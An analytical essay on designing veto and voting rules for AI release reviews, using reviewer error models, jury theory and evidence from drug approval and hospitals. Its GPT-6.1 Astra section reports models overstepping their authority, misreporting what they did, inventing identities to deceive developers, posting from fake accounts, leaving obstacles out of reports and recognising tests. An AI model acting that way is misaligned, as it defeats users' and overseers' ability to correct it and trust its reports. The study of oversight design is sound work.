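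Some people might welcome the threat of a lockdown because they think dangerous research should go ahead only if every major power consents. Aarne and Petrie think this would be more practical if research chips were subject to the veto while chips running existing products fell back to the baseline. A disagreement would then stop new development without cutting off hospitals or businesses that rely on current models.

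A company could borrow the idea without special chips by making its permission to offer a model expire every three months unless the safety committee renews it. But an expiry date does not guarantee that anyone will let a rule lapse. *Political Veto Points and the Politics of Drift*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, discusses American tax cuts that Republicans wrote to expire. Republicans expected intense pressure to renew the cuts, because wealthy people would receive the largest benefits just before the deadline. A committee deciding every three months whether to keep a popular product available would face similar pressure.

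States could also leave the treaty. Aarne and Petrie model two rival powers, setting the value of cooperation at 1 and the value of losing the race, or of a catastrophe, at 0. If winning is worth 1.5 and an uncontrolled race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, a state gains by cheating only if its chance of winning is above 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or about 74%. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to about 56%. Enforcing the treaty through chips makes cheating harder, but a state that found a way around it would gain a larger lead, because its rival's chips would still be restricted.

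Under unanimity, a new restriction needs everyone's consent, so even if no one cheats, the approver most willing to take risks decides how strict the rules can become, as management did with its 1-week preference. Adding approvers makes it more likely that one of them is very tolerant of risk, and it also slows negotiations.

The main alternative is a *k*-of-*n* rule, under which a change needs *k* votes out of *n*. Suppose five members decide how long to test models, and their preferences are 1, 3, 4, 6 and 8 weeks.

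| Votes needed | Rules that nobody can change | A 2-week rule | A 7-week rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1 to 8 weeks | Stays | Stays |
| 4 of 5 | 3 to 6 weeks | Four members can lengthen it | Four members can shorten it |
| 3 of 5 | 4 weeks only | Four members can lengthen it | Four members can shorten it |

Under a 4-of-5 rule, no member can block a change alone. The member who wants 1 week of testing can no longer prevent an increase from 2 weeks, and the member who wants 8 weeks can no longer prevent a cut from 7. Requiring fewer votes therefore helps safety only if most members want stricter rules than the current ones.

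The drawback in the chip treaty is that a majority could use the rules against a single state. It could slow down a type of chip that mainly one country uses, or press a leading developer to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on enough votes to block changes alone, which would restore their vetoes. A state might accept less voting power if it did not know whether it would end up in the majority, or if it found the baseline tolerable. But Aarne and Petrie doubt that any major power would accept a baseline that shut it out of advanced AI research indefinitely.

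## How many safe releases are stopped for each harmful one

Two reviewers who want the same thing can still disagree about a model because each sometimes makes mistakes. A reviewer can stop a safe release (a false stop) or approve a harmful one (a missed harm). Requiring a second approval reduces missed harms but adds false stops. The value of this trade depends mostly on how many harmful releases the first reviewer misses.

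### Adding a second approval

Suppose a company proposes 100 releases, of which 5 are harmful. Its reviewer stops 80% of the harmful releases and 5% of the safe ones. On average, the reviewer stops 4 harmful releases and 4.75 safe ones, or about 1.2 safe releases for each harmful one.

The company now adds a second reviewer, and releases need both approvals. The second reviewer is as accurate as the first and makes mistakes independently. She sees only the releases the first approved, which are 1 harmful one and 90.25 safe ones. She stops 80% of the harmful releases, leaving 0.2, and 5% of the safe ones, which adds 4.51 false stops and brings the total to 9.26.

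Her veto therefore prevents 0.8 harmful releases and blocks 4.51 safe ones, or about 5.6 safe for each harmful one. The company should want her veto only if a harmful release is more than about 5.6 times as bad as blocking a safe one.

The first reviewer stopped only 1.2 safe releases for each harmful one. That review removes most of the harmful releases but leaves almost all the safe ones, which the second reviewer can then block by mistake. Each further reviewer sees a higher proportion of safe releases.

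| Reviewers who must all approve | Missed harms | False stops | Safe releases the newest reviewer blocks per harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.75 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 9.26 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 13.55 | 27 |
| 4 | 0.008 | 17.62 | 127 |

To put this in symbols, let *h* be the share of proposed releases that are harmful, *m* the chance that a reviewer misses a harmful one, and *s* the chance that a reviewer approves a safe one. Let *C* be the cost of a harmful release and *F* the cost of a false stop. If the reviewers are identical and independent, the *n*th one is worth adding when

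*C*/*F* > [(1 − *h*)/*h*] × [(1 − *s*)/(1 − *m*)] × (*s*/*m*)^(*n* − 1)

In the example, the first bracket is 19, because there are 19 safe releases for each harmful one. The second is 0.0625, because a reviewer is one-sixteenth as likely to stop a safe release as a harmful one. The last term multiplies the threshold by 4.75 for each reviewer already in place.

Someone who thinks a harmful release would cost $500 billion and a false stop $1 billion has a cost ratio of 500. They should want four such reviewers but not a fifth, which is worth adding only if the ratio is above about 605. Someone who puts the ratio at 10 should want two. A false stop costs less if the company can fix the problem and release the model a month later, so the ratio also depends on how much a delay costs.

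The share of harmful releases matters just as much. If 1 release in 1,000 is harmful instead of 1 in 20, the second reviewer blocks about 297 safe releases for each harmful one. If 1 in 5 is harmful, she blocks about 1.2 for each harmful one. Jensen Huang and Paul Christiano could agree on the reviewers' accuracy and still reach opposite conclusions about a second veto if they disagreed about how many releases are harmful. A company could apply the second veto only to models that reach a high danger level in testing, where harmful releases should be more common, and leave routine updates to one reviewer.

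### Letting either reviewer approve

The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, compared two ways of combining fallible judges. In a "hierarchy", a project goes ahead only if both judges approve it. In a "polyarchy", either can approve it, so the second judge reviews whatever the first rejected. Sah and Stiglitz were interested in whole economies, and a market resembles a polyarchy because an inventor rejected by one firm can try another.

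A fraction α of their projects are good and earn *x*₁ each, while the bad ones lose *x*₂. Each judge approves a good project with probability *p*₁ and a bad one with the lower probability *p*₂. The hierarchy does better when

α*x*₁*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) < (1 − α)*x*₂*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)

With the invented company's figures, α and *p*₁ are both 0.95 and *p*₂ is 0.2, so the hierarchy does better if *x*₂ is more than 5.6 times *x*₁. This is the same threshold as before, although the comparison is different. Sah and Stiglitz explain it by imagining that both judges look at every project. The two systems differ only when the judges disagree, in which case the hierarchy rejects the project and the polyarchy approves it. The better system therefore depends on whether projects with split votes are worth having on average.

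If a company has only one reviewer, letting a second reviewer approve releases that the first rejected would save 4.51 safe releases and let through 0.8 more harmful ones. Giving the second reviewer a veto would have the opposite effect, of equal size. If the second review takes few resources, one of the two changes is therefore an improvement unless a harmful release is exactly 5.6 times as bad as a false stop. Someone who considers a harmful release 3 times as bad should want the company to add a right of appeal, not a veto. The right of appeal would reduce false stops from 4.75 to 0.24 and increase missed harms from 1 to 1.8.

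### Voting instead of vetoing

A company willing to pay for three reviewers has another option, which is to release a model if at least two of them approve.

| Rule | Missed harms | False stops |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 1 | 4.75 |
| Either of two can approve | 1.8 | 0.24 |
| Both of two must approve | 0.2 | 9.26 |
| Two of three must approve | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| All three must approve | 0.04 | 13.55 |

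The two-of-three vote makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than a single reviewer. It is also better than requiring both of two reviewers to approve, unless a harmful release is more than about 27 times as bad as a false stop. If it is 20 times as bad, for example, the existing single reviewer's mistakes are as bad as 24.75 false stops, compared with 13.3 for two reviewers with vetoes and 11.1 for the vote.

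More elaborate arrangements can do better still. If two pairs of reviewers look at each model and release requires approval from both members of either pair, 0.39 harmful releases get through and 0.90 safe ones are stopped. Sah and Stiglitz show that by repeating such arrangements on a larger scale, an organisation can get as close as it likes to perfect decisions, provided that its judges do better than chance. The cost of the judges prevents this. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) weighs the gain from more evaluation against that cost to find the best committee size and the best number of votes to require.

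These results explain why someone might favour more safety reviewers but oppose giving each a veto. The usual reply is that a majority can outvote the one person who has understood the danger. She might have evidence she cannot easily explain, and her objection would count the same as a vague doubt. Sah and Stiglitz's model leaves this out, since its judges are all equally good and tell each other only yes or no. If reviewers can explain their reasons and change each other's minds, they may do better than any voting rule in the table.

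### Reviewers with the same evidence

The calculations so far assume that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, but two people who read the same test report will often make the same mistake, particularly if the model behaved well only because it recognised the test.

Suppose the second reviewer sees the same evidence as the first and catches only 20% of the harmful releases that the first missed. She then prevents 0.2 harmful releases instead of 0.8. If she still wrongly stops 5% of the safe ones, she blocks about 23 safe releases for each harmful one, nearly as many as the third independent reviewer did.

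Sharing evidence could also make her less likely to block safe releases, because a model that looked fine to the first reviewer would usually look fine to her. If she blocks only 1% of them, she stops about 4.5 safe releases for each harmful one, fewer than the independent reviewer. The value of any added veto depends on *c*, the share of already approved harmful releases that the new reviewer would catch, and *b*, the share of already approved safe releases that she would block. If the existing reviewers let through *H* harmful releases and *S* safe ones, her veto is worth adding when *C*/*F* > *bS*/*cH*.

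This condition applies whether or not the reviewers are independent, and it favours specialists who rarely refuse. Suppose a specialist refuses only when she has strong evidence of a particular danger, such as a model's ability to help make a virus. She catches 40% of the harmful releases that the first reviewer missed and wrongly stops 0.5% of the safe ones. She prevents half as many harmful releases as the independent generalist, but she blocks only 1.1 safe releases for each harmful one she stops. A company could get such a reviewer by choosing someone who has her own tests and limiting her veto to a short list of reasons.

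The worst reviewer to add would be someone who reads the same reports as the first reviewer but is more suspicious. She would block many more safe releases and have little new information to help her find the harmful ones.

### When the most pessimistic reviewer decides

Even well-informed people who care only about the common good will disagree about whether something is worth doing. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) studied situations in which any one of several people can go ahead alone. If each relies on her own judgement, the group acts more often than it should, because one person who overestimates the benefits can act for everyone. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

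If anyone can block a release, the group acts less often than it should, because one person who overestimates the danger can stop it. Suppose a release is worth 1 unit to the world, and five reviewers estimate its value with independent errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each reviewer has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that the release would do harm, so that is the chance of a false stop if one reviewer decides. If any of the five can block the release, the chance rises to 58%, although no reviewer has become more cautious. Likewise, a release worth −1 unit has a 58% chance of going ahead if any one of five companies can release it.

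When many reviewers in an AI company can each veto a release, the one with the most pessimistic estimate decides, so the company may stop safe releases. But if several companies can build similar models, the company with the most optimistic estimate decides whether one is released. One company's vetoes therefore cannot prevent a harmful release if its competitors have none.

Reviewers can reduce the effect by taking each other's decisions into account. In the invented company, the first reviewer stops 8.75 releases in 100, and 4 of them are harmful, so when his tests produce a warning sign, the chance of harm is 46%. The second reviewer uses equally good tests but sees only releases that he has approved, so when her tests produce a warning sign, the chance of harm is only 15%. If she ignores his approval and believes the chance is 46%, she will stop releases that she would have allowed if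 she had known it was 15%.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that rational agents who can act alone are less exposed to the original unilateralist's curse than people think, because they allow for their own errors. A reviewer with a veto can make the same allowance, but should do so only if the earlier approval is evidence that the release is safe. If the first reviewer approves everything management wants, she learns nothing from his approval and should trust her own tests.

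Bostrom and his co-authors recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people should be reluctant to act on their own judgement when others in the same position disagree. The principle favours restraint when someone is deciding whether to publish something dangerous, but it favours letting a release go ahead when a lone reviewer wants to block what four careful colleagues approve.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another online essay, points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not clearly support their principle of conformity. If people who acted without general consent often did good, giving everyone a veto may do more harm than the bell curve suggests, because it would have stopped them. But the historical record mostly covers actions whose damage the world could survive, and people who fear AI expect some of its harms to be permanent.

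### Who gets the blame

A reviewer's own interests can make these errors worse. Suppose a harmful release does the public 10 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. A reviewer who shares the public's interests should block a release if its chance of being harmful is above 1/11, or about 9%.

If the reviewer approves a model that does serious damage, investigators will find her signature on the approval. If she blocks a model that would have been safe, most of the customers it would have helped will never know. If she expects 100 times as much blame for a missed harm as for a false stop, she will protect herself by blocking any model with more than about a 1% chance of being harmful. From the public's point of view, every release she blocks with a risk between 1% and 9% is a false stop.

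In the invented company, 1.1% of the releases that pass the first reviewer are harmful. The second reviewer would therefore approve a release only if her own tests made the model look safer than average, and would block it if they were inconclusive. She need not be timid or badly informed to do this. Getting her to decide differently would require changing what happens to her when she blocks a safe release or approves a harmful one.

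The person holding the veto can also be biased toward approval. A head of safety who works for a chief executive with a launch date hears about every false stop, because she works alongside the engineers and sales staff it delays. A missed harm may fall on strangers months later, and nobody may trace it to the model. She therefore expects more blame for delay than for harm, and will approve releases that the public would want her to stop. An outside regulator is more likely to make false stops than an employee who reports to management, and less likely to miss harms.

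Sah and Stiglitz leave incentives out of their basic model, though they think incentives are important. They argue that organisations perform badly because of honest mistakes as well as bad motives, and that the two need separate attention. Paying a safety committee well and protecting its members from dismissal would give them less reason to please management, but would not make their tests more accurate. More accurate tests would not help much if the members still expected blame from only one side.

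### Evidence from mutual funds

These predictions are hard to test in most organisations, because nobody records what happened to the projects they rejected. Mutual funds are an exception. A share that a fund decided not to buy still has a public price, so a researcher can check whether the decision was a mistake.

Felipe Csaszar (2012), in *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance*, studied more than 150,000 stock-picking decisions by 609 funds. He used the research firm Morningstar's descriptions to work out how each fund made decisions, for example whether one manager could buy a share alone or needed others to agree. Funds that required more agreement bought fewer shares. They also made fewer bad purchases and missed more good ones, as Sah and Stiglitz's model predicts.

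This is good evidence that requiring more approvals pushes errors in the predicted direction, and Csaszar could check it against actual outcomes instead of opinions. It is weaker evidence about the size of the effect at an AI company. Funds choose their own structure, so cautious managers may prefer committees, and a bad share purchase loses a known and limited amount of money. A fund also makes hundreds of similar decisions, while an AI company makes only a few major releases a year. At 5 releases a year, a company would take 20 years to accumulate the 100 proposals in the invented example, and its models would have changed completely by then.

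### Error rates for drugs

Drug approval is the field where people have thought hardest about how to trade off the two errors. There, a missed harm is approving a drug that doesn't work, so that patients suffer its side effects for nothing, and a false stop is rejecting a drug that does work. The conventional US standard allows a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing a trial by luck.

For decades, the Food and Drug Administration generally expected a drug to succeed in two trials, so failing either one could block it. If the trials are independent, a useless drug passes both about once in 1,600 attempts. If each trial has a 90% chance of detecting a drug that works, 19% of effective drugs fail at least one, compared with 10% when there is only one trial.

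In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat used data on the burden of disease in the United States to estimate the harm to patients from approving ineffective drugs and from rejecting effective ones. They then calculated the rate of false approvals that would minimise total expected harm for each of 25 of the most lethal diseases. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few good treatments, the best rate was between about 24% and 28%, roughly ten times the conventional standard. For prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, about half the standard. If their estimates of harm are right, the conventional standard is much too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lenient for prostate cancer.

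The difference arises because a patient with pancreatic cancer loses little by trying a drug that doesn't work and a great deal by missing one that does. By the same logic, a safety committee would vary its strictness according to each release's potential benefit and harm. It might accept more uncertainty about a model that helps hospitals find tumours than about one that finds security flaws.

The comparison with drug approval is limited in two ways. A regulator can estimate how many people a disease kills, but nobody has comparable figures for harm from advanced AI, so a company would have to guess the most important number in the calculation. The risks of a cancer drug also fall mostly on people who might benefit from it, while many of the possible victims of an AI model would never have used it. That is a reason to give missed harms more weight than patients might when choosing for themselves.

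### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. This is among the clearest examples of an AI company stopping a finished model on safety grounds, and it shows how little outsiders can learn from one such decision.

The model had become worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two ways. First, it exceeded its authority. According to the Wall Street Journal's account, relayed by the Greek news site Reporter.gr in *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών για την ασφάλεια* (2026), it went ahead with tasks without first asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when this might have been unsafe. Second, it was deceptive, in that it did not always tell users accurately what it had and had not done. Jackson (2026) observes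 in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that these failings are worse together than separately. A user can correct a model that oversteps if it reports what it did, but may not notice if it does not.

The model was also better than OpenAI's earlier models in some respects. It completed demanding tasks without help more often, wrote better, and was less prone to "laziness", OpenAI's word for giving up when a task becomes difficult. This last improvement and the model's failings may have had a common cause, because a model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle is also more likely to go around a restriction.

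Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to journalists. Beaumont reports in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns. The press accounts otherwise attribute the decision to the company as a whole, and do not identify whether Sam Altman, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee made the final choice. Jackson calls the decision "seemingly unilateral", meaning that no one outside OpenAI required it.

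Jackson thinks OpenAI was probably right to withhold the model, but that a private company should not be making that decision. He notes that users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic's models, pressure that could lead OpenAI or a competitor to decide differently next time. He answers the suspicion that OpenAI withheld the model for publicity by pointing out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems.

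An outsider can't tell whether this stop was correct, because nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had released the model. Every successful veto has this problem, even when nothing is kept secret. When a company releases a harmful model, the world finds out, but when it withholds a model, nobody can see whether that prevented a disaster. Even the fairly good reviewer in the invented company is wrong in 4.75 of every 8.75 stops, so a stop alone would not make it more likely than not that the model was harmful.

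The new model should also be compared with what people used instead, which was mostly GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI averted only the difference between the harm the new model would have done and the harm the old one went on doing. On the day OpenAI announced its decision, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations. Jackson's examples include inventing identities to deceive developers and posting comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

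A later release gives some indirect evidence. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after it withheld GPT-6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Jackson reports that OpenAI had planned to build its next versions on the same base model as GPT-6.1. If GPT-6.2 had clearly fixed both failings, the delay would look worthwhile.

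OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. That omission resembles one of the two reasons OpenAI gave for withholding GPT-6.1. GPT-6.1's reports may have been much less accurate, or OpenAI may have accepted a weakness in November that it had refused to accept in September. It may also have relied on the additional monitoring it introduced with GPT-6.2 Astra.

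The scores are also harder to compare than they look. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. He argues that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground.

OpenAI has published safety tests for the models released before and after GPT-6.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers whether the model respects restrictions and warnings and whether it deceives users, for instance when its search tool is broken. For GPT-6.1, the public has only Jain's description and press reports. If OpenAI released GPT-6.1's scores on the same tests, outsiders could see how far it fell below its predecessor and whether GPT-6.2 recovered the difference. They could also judge whether OpenAI applied the same standard to all three models, though they still would not know what GPT-6.1 would have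 done once released.

OpenAI might also have been able to release the model to only some customers. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) mentions that Anthropic offered its Claude Mythos model only to approved organisations. Limited access could have let some customers benefit from the better model and shown OpenAI how often the model overstepped in ordinary work. It could also have exposed those customers to a model that did not always tell them what it had done.

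## Whether more reviewers means less careful review

The figures for a second reviewer are based on the assumption that each reviewer stops 80% of the harmful releases she sees, however many others are checking. Critics of extra vetoes doubt this. A reviewer may check less thoroughly because someone else will also look, or drop a doubt because everyone else has approved. Development teams may also take more risks if they expect a later check to catch their mistakes.

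### Relying on the other reviewer

In the invented company, one careful reviewer misses 1 of the 5 harmful releases and two careful reviewers miss 0.2. If each of the two relies a little on the other and stops only 60% of harmful releases instead of 80%, together they miss 40% of 40%, or 16%. That is 0.8 harmful releases, still fewer than the 1 that a single careful reviewer misses.

If both reviewers continue to stop 5% of safe releases, the second veto still adds 4.51 false stops but now prevents only 0.2 harmful releases. It therefore blocks about 23 safe releases for each harmful one it prevents, compared with 5.6 when both reviewers were careful.

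If each reviewer's catch rate falls below about 55%, the pair misses more than 20% of harmful releases, which is worse than one careful reviewer. With three reviewers, the break-even rate is about 42%. An outsider would find the decline hard to notice, because a release with three signatures looks better checked than a release with one.

The best-known version of this argument is about nuclear power plants. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards and patrols at American nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) argued that more guards might produce less security. Guards who know that others are on duty may watch less closely, which he called social shirking. People who feel better protected may take more risks, which he called overcompensation. He also warned of common-mode error, in which a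 single fault defeats several safeguards together, as could happen if an extra guard helped thieves from the inside. An AI company takes a similar risk when it gives another reviewer access to an unreleased model, because an attacker could bribe or deceive that person.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and added guards to it one by one. Common-mode errors could make the system less secure as it grew. Shirking made it inefficient and worsened the common-mode errors, but overcompensation did not cause it to backfire. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, so they show which of Sagan's mechanisms would matter most if guards behaved as he feared, but they are not evidence that guards behave that way.

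In *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, a reply to Sagan, Bunn suggested other ways a larger guard force could do worse. For example, guards might stop feeling like valued members of a team. He cited interviews with guards as some evidence that the effects he added were happening at American plants after 2001. But he also pointed out that these arguments, including Sagan's, only show that a plant should think carefully about how many guards it needs. More guards might still bring a substantial benefit. The same is true of reviewers. Two who each stop 70% of harmful releases would together miss 9% if their errors are independent, while one who stops 80% misses 20%.

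### Bystanders

Psychologists have studied a similar tendency in emergencies. In an experiment that John Darley and Bibb Latané published in 1968, students talking over an intercom heard another participant apparently have a seizure. Of those who believed that nobody else could hear it, 85% went for help before it ended, compared with 31% of those who believed that four other people were listening.

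Later research has found that this "bystander effect" depends on the emergency. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites a meta-analysis by Fischer and colleagues, which pooled the results of many experiments and found that the effect did not hold in violent or dangerous emergencies. In those, people were sometimes more likely to step in when others were present. Security camera footage of public aggression in the Netherlands, South Africa and Britain likewise shows somebody intervening in about nine incidents out of ten.

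Safety reviews are not much like street fights, however. According to *Bystanders’ Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* (2026), the meta-analysis found a weaker bystander effect when people saw the situation as dangerous, when the perpetrator was present and when helping carried a physical risk. For a reviewer reading test results, the danger is uncertain and distant, no perpetrator is present, and objecting means an argument with colleagues. If the findings transfer at all, they suggest that reviewers are more like the students with the intercom than the crowd at a fight.

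People also hold back when they think someone nearby is better qualified. *Bystanders' willingness to assist using automated external defibrillators during cardiac arrest* (2024) found that people were less willing to help someone whose heart had stopped if they could identify a more competent bystander. Similarly, a board member with no technical background may defer to the head of safety, who may assume that the board has weighed the wider risks.

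People who feel less responsible do not always do less. In a Spanish experiment reported in *Willingness to help women victims of intimate partner violence* (2024), about 1,550 people read about a man abusing his partner, with either one witness or several. They rated the witness's responsibility slightly lower when there were several (5.14 on average, compared with 5.45 for one witness). Their stated willingness to call the police hardly changed, from 6.01 to 5.91, and the difference could easily be due to chance. These were answers about an imagined scene, and people may overstate how willing they would be to act. Even so, if a company surveyed its reviewers and found that they felt less responsible, that would not show that they were catching fewer problems.

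### When everyone else has approved

Reviewers who work as hard as ever can still approve models that worry them. If a release needs everyone's approval, one reviewer's vote changes the outcome only when all the others approve. She can therefore reason as if they had all approved, which would be evidence that her doubts are mistaken.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, analyzed juries that must agree unanimously to convict. A juror who thinks the defendant is innocent may still vote guilty, because her vote changes the verdict only if the other eleven vote guilty, which suggests they have seen evidence of guilt. They found that a unanimity rule can lead to a high probability of both convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty, and that the chance of convicting an innocent person can rise with the size of the jury. In a release decision, unanimous approval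 corresponds to a unanimous conviction, and releasing a harmful model corresponds to convicting an innocent person.

In the invented company, a reviewer whose tests produce a warning sign should put the chance of harm at 46% if she knows nothing else, and at 15% if one other equally good reviewer has approved. If two others have approved, it is 3.6%, and if three have, 0.8%. If everyone agrees that a harmful release is 20 times as bad as a false stop, they should block any release with more than about a 4.8% chance of harm. With two reviewers, each should therefore block the release if her own tests produce a warning sign, but with three, a reviewer who trusts the other two should approve despite it.

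But if all three ignored their warnings, their approvals would mean nothing, and each would again have reason to object. In the stable outcome, or equilibrium, each reviewer ignores some but not all of her warnings. The table gives the share they ignore when they have the same aims, run separate tests, and vote without talking to each other.

| Reviewers who must all approve | Warnings each reviewer ignores | Missed harms if nobody ignored a warning | Missed harms in equilibrium | False stops in equilibrium |
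|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 0.2 | 0.2 | 9.26 |
| 3 | 4% | 0.04 | 0.06 | 13.03 |
| 5 | 35% | 0.002 | 0.12 | 14.53 |
| 10 | 65% | Almost none | 0.18 | 15.49 |

Each additional reviewer after the third makes the company miss more harmful releases and block more safe ones. With ten reviewers, it misses almost as many harmful releases as with two, and blocks far more safe ones.

The reviewers in the table are sensible to ignore some warnings under this rule. If five of them blocked every release that produced a warning, they would stop 21.5 safe releases out of 95. Feddersen and Pesendorfer blame the rule for this, and found that many other rules, including a simple majority, produce fewer errors of both kinds. If the invented company had ten reviewers and released a model when seven approved, no reviewer would gain by ignoring her own tests. The company would miss 0.004 harmful releases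 and wrongly stop 0.1 safe ones. Ten reviewers with entirely separate evidence are hard to find, so a real company would do less well, but it would still have the same reason to prefer voting.

### Testing the theory with coloured balls

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested the theory on groups of three and six people. Each group had to decide which of two jars it had been assigned. Each member privately saw one ball drawn from the jar, and the ball's colour indicated the right jar more often than not. The researchers varied whether choosing the jar that stood for guilt required a majority or a unanimous vote, and whether members could deliberate first.

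Under the unanimity rule, a large fraction of people voted for "guilt" even though their own ball pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. This is the theory's most surprising prediction, and it held up among people with no training in the theory.

The groups' decisions matched the theory less well. Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted that unanimity would produce more wrongful convictions than majority voting, but in the experiment it produced fewer. For groups that did not deliberate, Guarnaschelli and colleagues explain both findings with a model in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes. Under a unanimity rule, one stray vote for innocence prevents a conviction, so random mistakes protect the innocent.

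The experiment suggests that requiring unanimous approval for AI releases would still stop more harmful models than a majority vote, as supporters of unanimity expect, but fewer than they would calculate by assuming that every reviewer votes on her own evidence. The comparison is loose because participants knew exactly how reliable a ball was, whereas a safety reviewer has to guess how reliable her tests are and how carefully her colleagues have looked. A reviewer who doubts her colleagues has less reason to set her own warning aside.

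### Letting reviewers talk

Coughlan, in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, objected that Feddersen and Pesendorfer had left out two ordinary features of trials. Jurors talk before they vote, and a jury that cannot agree produces a mistrial instead of an acquittal. He found that, under fairly general conditions, adding either feature to the model can make it rational for jurors to vote honestly, and requiring a unanimous verdict then minimises errors.

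Discussion works because jurors no longer have to guess what the others know. In the invented company, a reviewer with a warning would tell the other two about it. If neither of them had seen a warning, all three would put the chance of harm at 3.6% and approve. If one of the other two had also seen a warning, all three would put it at about 74% and refuse. They would use all the evidence, and nobody would have to vote against her own judgement.

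If a jury must be unanimous both to convict and to acquit, and a split vote leads to a mistrial, a juror's vote affects the result when all the others vote guilty and also when they all vote innocent. She can no longer assume that her vote matters only when the others are sure of guilt, so she has more reason to vote on her own impression. A company could copy this rule by releasing a model only if every reviewer approved, cancelling it only if every reviewer objected, and running more tests if they disagreed.

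Honest discussion depends on the reviewers wanting roughly the same thing. A head of product who wants to launch has a reason to play down a worrying result, and a very strict reviewer has a reason to keep quiet about a reassuring one. After further work on discussion, Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that a unanimity rule "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought". One drawback of appointing a reviewer who is stricter than management is therefore that colleagues may tell her less.

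### Taking more risk because someone will check

Overcompensation changes what reviewers receive. If a safety committee will look for ways to misuse a model, the team that built it may skip the week it would have spent doing so itself, or may propose a release it would otherwise have been too nervous to suggest.

How much this matters depends on how good the later check is. One careful reviewer misses 20% of harmful releases and two miss 4%, so teams would have to propose 25 harmful releases in every 100, instead of 5, to cancel out the benefit of the second reviewer. That seems unlikely. But if the reviewers rely on each other and each stops only 60%, together they miss 16%, and an increase from 5 to 6.25 would be enough. A small increase in risk-taking can therefore cancel out the benefit of a second veto when shirking has weakened it.

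A veto can also make proposers more careful. If a refusal delays a team's launch by two months and embarrasses its leader, the team may test more thoroughly before submitting the model. Management in the ten-week example responded to the veto in the same way, proposing only what the committee would accept. A committee is more likely to have this effect if it refuses openly and predictably. If it nearly always approves models after a light review, it encourages teams to rely on it for testing.

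### Second checks in hospitals

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a drug before one of them gives it to a patient, particularly if a mistake would be dangerous. Like two reviewers at an AI company, the nurses look for the same mistakes, and a hospital can observe how many they miss.

The evidence for double-checking medication is weaker than the popularity of the practice suggests. *Double checking the administration of medicines* (Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara, 2012) found only limited evidence, mostly from studies that asked nurses whether they thought double-checking helped. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox, Li and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies, three of them of good quality. One of those three found fewer errors with a second check. None of the studies found a difference in harm to patients.

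*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older study that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with one nurse checking and 2.12 with two. If the first nurse was equally careful in both cases, the second caught about 29% of the mistakes that would otherwise have reached a patient. That is closer to the 20% caught by the invented company's reviewer who reads the same evidence as her colleague than to the 80% caught by its independent reviewer. The researchers doubted that such a small effect mattered clinically.

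One explanation is that the second nurse often does not check independently. In a "primed" check, she already knows the answer the first nurse expects, for instance because the first has read out the dose. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) observed nurses caring for children in hospital. Primed checks were very common, and they reduced neither the number nor the severity of errors compared with a single check.

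Staff also skip much of the double-checking procedure. In a 2025 simulation, *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff prepared and gave an opioid in a room where researchers had planted hazards. They found or avoided a median of 6 of the 8 hazards but carried out a median of 1 of the 7 double-check steps. The most common step was checking the dose, which 48% of them did. A systematic review, *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (2026), lists reasons that include interruptions, heavy workloads, a lack of second nurses and a belief that the check is unnecessary. It also warns that a record of a completed check does not mean that the second nurse did one.

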